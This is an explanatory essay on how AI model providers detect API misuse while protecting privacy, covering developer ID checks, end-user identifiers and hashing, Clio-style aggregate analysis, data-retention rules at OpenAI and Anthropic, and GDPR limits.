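A provider investigating an account can try to learn who is behind its requests, what the requests say, or both. Knowing who sent the requests helps the provider link accounts, keep banned customers from returning, and block one end user instead of a whole application. Reading them helps it judge whether they are off topic or harmful. A provider can have one kind of information without the other, such as when it has a copy of a developer's passport but hasn't read the application's traffic, or when it has read a phishing email but doesn't know who asked for it.

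Checking a developer's identity affects a person or firm that has chosen to do business with the provider, while reading requests mostly affects end users. These users may have entered details about a debt or an illness into an application without knowing that another company would receive them.

### Verifying developers

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking for a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use some of its newer models. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so someone who wanted 500 verified accounts at once would need IDs from 500 people. This mainly makes accounts more expensive. In the earlier example of a reseller that replaces banned accounts, raising the cost of an account from $3 to $30 gave the provider four or five days to find each account instead of 11 hours.

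Identity verification does little against a thief who uses an honest developer's key, because the provider has verified the developer whose key was stolen. It also can't establish what an application is for. A developer with a genuine passport can register a recipe adviser and run a phishing service, though the provider could then at least give the police a name. Resellers can also work through other people's identities. The Beijing resellers Feldman describes use accounts registered abroad.

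Stricter checks make more sense for more dangerous models. OpenAI reviews applicants for its specialist cybersecurity models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. Before sending any requests, customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also list the network addresses they will use. A stolen key is much less useful if it works only from the victim's own network.

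Some of the main legal proposals on customer identity concern rented computing power, not requests to a finished model. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those that train large AI models. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of restricted chips. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to document their general models and assess the serious risks of the most powerful ones, but imposes no general duty to identify users.

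### A customer's customers

Banks have a similar problem with payment processors, which hold an account at a bank and use it to move money for merchants the bank has never dealt with. US banking regulators' *BSA/AML Examination Manual*, a guide to inspecting banks' controls on money laundering, recommends that a bank review how the processor checks new merchants and whether it resells its services. It also recommends that the bank learn the names, locations, lines of business and payment volumes of the processor's major merchants, confirm that these are real businesses, and watch for high rates of returned payments.

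The manual's questions concern merchants, not their customers. Among model accounts, the nearest equivalent of a payment processor is a multi-model platform or an authorised reseller, and the recipe adviser is like one of its merchants. A provider could reasonably ask the platform who its largest developers are and what they build. The recipe adviser's end users are more like the merchant's customers. If the provider insisted on verifying them too, 2,000 people would have to show a passport to get recipe advice, and the developer would have to protect passport records that thieves might want more than the API key.

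A bank can judge a payment processor partly by its returned payments, because shoppers dispute charges they don't recognise. A model provider rarely gets such complaints, so it has more reason to ask how the developer controls access, such as whether users must log in.

### Identifiers for end users

A provider can tell end users apart without knowing their names if the developer labels each request with a code for the end user who sent it. Suppose 1% of the recipe application's requests normally concern programming. If requests were independent, the chance that five or more of an end user's ten requests concern programming would be about one in 40 million. The true chance is much higher, because someone who asks for a program often asks for changes to it, but the pattern would still stand out. Without the codes, five programming requests from one end user would be hard to notice among the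 usual 50 a day.

OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and Anthropic also makes them optional. OpenAI does give developers a strong incentive to use them, because if its cybersecurity safeguards detect suspicious activity on an account without identifiers, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. With identifiers, it may cut off only the person concerned, after a human review and warnings. Identifiers can also reach OpenAI and Anthropic through an intermediary. Vercel forwards them even when a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock runs the model.

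It is hard to tell how many developers send identifiers. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi et al., 2026) searched 692 open-source projects for code that handles several users but leaves out the identifier, and flagged only five projects. This is weak evidence that the other 687 send one. The search tool examined one file at a time, so it could have missed code spread over several files, and many of the projects may serve only one person. The description of how the researchers tested this search also refers to identifying the model instead of the user, so it is unclear exactly what the tool counted.

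Both OpenAI and Anthropic ask developers to hash a user's details instead of sending them. A hash function turns text into a string of fixed length, and the same email address always gives the same string. Nobody can calculate the address from the string, but anyone can guess an address, hash it and compare the results. A single graphics card can test billions of guesses a second, and a provider already has the addresses of its own customers. A plain hash therefore doesn't hide an address from a provider that is determined to find it. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, or by sending a random code instead and keeping the list that matches codes to people.

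Better privacy makes some misuse harder to track. If two applications send plain hashes of the same email address, the provider can see that a person it blocked on one application has moved to the other. If each developer hashes the address with a different secret key, the same person appears to the provider as two different users.

Identifiers are least reliable when the developer is dishonest, because the provider cannot check that each one belongs to a real person. A developer could divide one customer's requests among many invented users, or give a blocked customer a new identifier. If the provider blocked only the invented users, the misuse could continue under other identifiers. OpenAI limits this by also counting violations against the whole organisation. To detect this, a provider could look for identifiers that appear only once, or for a conversation that continues under a different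 identifier. But legitimate applications without a login also produce many identifiers that appear only once, since OpenAI suggests sending a session ID for visitors who have not signed in.

The codes are more helpful against key theft. If the furniture shop's server attaches a code to every request, a thief who sends requests directly with the stolen key may leave it out. A thousand requests without codes would then be a good reason to contact the shop.

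### Who reads the requests?

A provider could let its investigators read any conversation. This would give them the best chance of noticing a kind of misuse that no classifier was built to detect, but they could read only a tiny fraction of the traffic. If 100,000 applications each sent 5,000 requests a day, the provider would receive 500 million requests daily. In practice, only software can read everything, so the provider has to decide what the software may keep or show to people.

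Investigators could read only the sessions that the software flags. This would expose far fewer people than reading every session, but could still expose many. The Iris Cyber Probe flagged 5.44% of benign sessions. At that rate, investigators would open about 270 of every 5,000 benign sessions, some of which could contain medical questions or unreleased code. A second automated check would reduce that number but would also miss some misuse.

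A provider can instead discard the text and keep metadata, such as the time, length and account of each request. It can still notice a sudden jump in volume, but an investigator has little to examine. The last option is for software to read the conversations and show people only aggregates, which describe groups of conversations without revealing any one of them.

### Clio and its successors

Anthropic introduced Clio, the best-known system of this last kind, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

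1. A Claude model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as its language and what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out personal details.
2. Software converts the notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. A Claude model writes a title and description for each group, again without personal details. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
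4. A Claude model arranges the groups into broader themes and checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the result.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. It also found kinds of conversation that its classifiers tended to flag by mistake, including job seekers' questions about their CVs and discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons.

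Anthropic had to trace the group back to the spam accounts to remove them. Aggregation therefore protects people's privacy only until investigators find something they want to act on. The minimum group size also makes Clio much better suited to finding a pool of accounts than a lone attacker. If one person sends 5,000 requests for malware and nobody else asks for anything similar, Clio discards the group because it contains only one account.

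Much of Clio's privacy protection depends on a model following instructions, which it may not always do. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, instead uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one conversation can only slightly change the probability of any result. This requires adding random noise, so the system's descriptions lose some detail.

Other successors mainly study ordinary use. Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index since February 2025, and OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used models to classify conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. In 2026, both companies applied a similar approach to misuse. Software reads the text and people get a limited result, but that result is now an alert about a particular customer.

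### Thirty days, or none

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, including prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. With OpenAI's approval, customers can use zero data retention, which keeps customer content out of these logs, but they become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

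Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse, and it may hold encrypted data from recent prompts for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. It also treats account details, billing information and usage statistics separately from customer content. It could therefore still profile customers by usage volume, but profiling them by topic would be much harder.

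From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them, even for business customers who had previously had zero retention. Anthropic argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open some of them, such as those its systems have flagged, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

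If a customer uses these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained text stays with Amazon or Google. Anthropic handles the text if the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon. Comparing prompts from a network like those behind the distillation campaigns could therefore require cooperation between companies that each hold part of the text.

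Many businesses objected to Anthropic's new rule requiring data logs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the rule with Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that earlier checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately. OpenAI's new system looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected violation, and the customer gets the full alert.

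Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan, with a phased release due to start in autumn 2026. Customers would be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's software would analyse a rolling window of traffic. These are the main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the text is | What the provider's staff can see |
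|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Logs that may include prompts and answers |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | With the customer | Type and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention, imposed on specific customers to investigate or prevent severe risks | With OpenAI, if its classifiers flag the content | Flagged content |
| Anthropic's rule for its most capable models | With Anthropic or a cloud platform, usually for 30 days | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
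| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | With the customer, if it chooses | No content needed, because alerts go to the customer |

Sending alerts to the customer works well for key theft. If someone steals a bank's key, the bank wants to know, and its security team can read the requests without showing them to anyone else. But if the customer is the culprit, such as a developer who runs a phishing service behind a recipe adviser, the alert only warns them that the misuse has been detected. OpenAI at least receives enough information to consider cutting the developer off.

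Both companies reduce this risk by choosing who gets these terms. OpenAI approves zero-retention customers individually. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that until its new safeguards are ready, eligible customers can have zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal business applications. A company usually knows its employees much better than a public chatbot's developer knows its visitors. In effect, customers can keep what they write more private if they disclose more about who they are. However, OpenAI's approval of a customer for its specialist cybersecurity models does not automatically include zero retention.

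False alarms are also harder to correct when the provider's reviewers cannot read the text. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help confirm misuse and clear false positives, but with these systems only the customer's own staff can do that. If OpenAI decides to restrict an account, its reviewers cannot read what caused the alert unless the customer shares it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk about such systems at OpenAI, Tetali lists appeals among the remaining challenges.

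### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when the text or an identifier relates to an identifiable person. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. The furniture shop would usually be the controller and the model provider its processor. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) includes monitoring for abuse among the services OpenAI performs for the customer. A provider that used the same data for its own purposes could become a controller, with wider duties towards the end users.

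Under Article 5 of the GDPR, companies must collect personal data for specific purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. A shop that receives a customer's question about a late sofa can probably justify checking it for fraud, since fraud prevention counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation. It would have much more trouble justifying a profile of the customer's health or politics, because such data has extra protection under Article 9.

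Article 5 also requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". If a provider can find stolen keys from usage volumes and network addresses, it needs another reason to keep the conversations. Hashed identifiers may still be personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may be personal for one company but not for another, depending on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. A plain hash of an email address is therefore more likely than a random code to be personal data for a provider.

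Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person must then be able to get human intervention and contest the result. Losing a tool needed for work or medical care might count as a significant effect, though losing a recipe adviser hardly would. A business cannot invoke the article for itself. A decision may still count as solely automated if a human reviewer always accepts the computer's suggestion. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and a score for suspected misuse could raise the same issue. The European Commission proposed changes to several parts of the GDPR in November 2025, so some of these limits may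 change.

### How much text does detection need?

The case for reading requests is based on the harm that misuse does to outsiders. The target of a phishing email, for example, has no contract with the provider or the developer and cannot opt out. This is a good reason to look for serious harm, but not to read customers' messages to a furniture shop's chatbot in case a pupil has asked it about algebra.

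It also assumes that the provider is well placed to notice the harm. That is true for a campaign spread over hundreds of accounts, because each developer sees only a small part of it. When someone repurposes one chatbot, the developer can see the visitor's session and knows the business, so the provider adds less by reading the text. If the developer is dishonest, the provider may be the only honest party with access to the text.

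The case for reading conversations also assumes that doing so prevents enough harm to justify the intrusion, but the evidence for this is thin. Providers describe campaigns they have stopped, but their accounts don't include how many attackers continued with an open-weight model or how many harmless conversations reviewers opened.

Opponents of monitoring can point out that end users often don't know the model provider exists. Under the GDPR, a developer's privacy notice may name only a category of recipients, such as "technology suppliers". Developers could easily write clearer notices, but few people read privacy notices, and someone who needs an answer from a hospital's chatbot may have no real alternative to using it.

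Stored text can also be used for purposes other than detecting misuse. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would normally have deleted, including some from its API. The order lasted until September. It did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. If the text is moved to the customer's cloud account, the provider does not hold it, though a court could still ask the customer for it.

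Metadata can reveal private information too. A provider that never reads a message can still learn something about a person's health if their code appears every night on an application for people with gambling problems. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise conversations about money laundering from only the size and timing of encrypted data packets. For many of the 28 models they tested, the classifiers could find 5–20% of such conversations without a false alarm, even when other conversations were 10,000 times as common. This is encouraging for detecting misuse without reading text, but it also weakens the claim that metadata is harmless.

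How much text a provider needs depends on the detection method:

| Method | Does it need the text? | What the provider has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a sudden rise in use | No | Counts for each account |
| Check for new networks or missing identifiers | No | Addresses and codes |
| Links through payment cards or timing | No | Account and request records |
| Comparison of request and answer lengths | No | Token counts |
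| Probe that reads the model's activations | Yes, while the model runs | Harm scores |
| Test against the stated purpose | Yes, briefly | The purpose and daily totals |
| Search for repeated templates | Yes, briefly | Hashes of the text, if the copies are exact |
| Search for tasks split over many requests | Yes | The text or detailed notes, for as long as the task lasts |

The first four methods could find most large key thefts and many pools of linked accounts, but they could not show what those accounts were doing. A phishing service that pays its bills and grows slowly might look ordinary.

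When a method needs the text only briefly, a provider can delete the conversation and keep a result, much as Cahill and colleagues summarised each phone customer in 200 bytes. The result may still be sensitive. A signature showing that a third of one end user's questions concern depression is a kind of health record. Lists of numbers that represent meaning, like those in Liu and colleagues' detector, are not safely anonymous either. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short passages exactly from such lists. Providers should protect any lists they store almost as carefully as the original messages.
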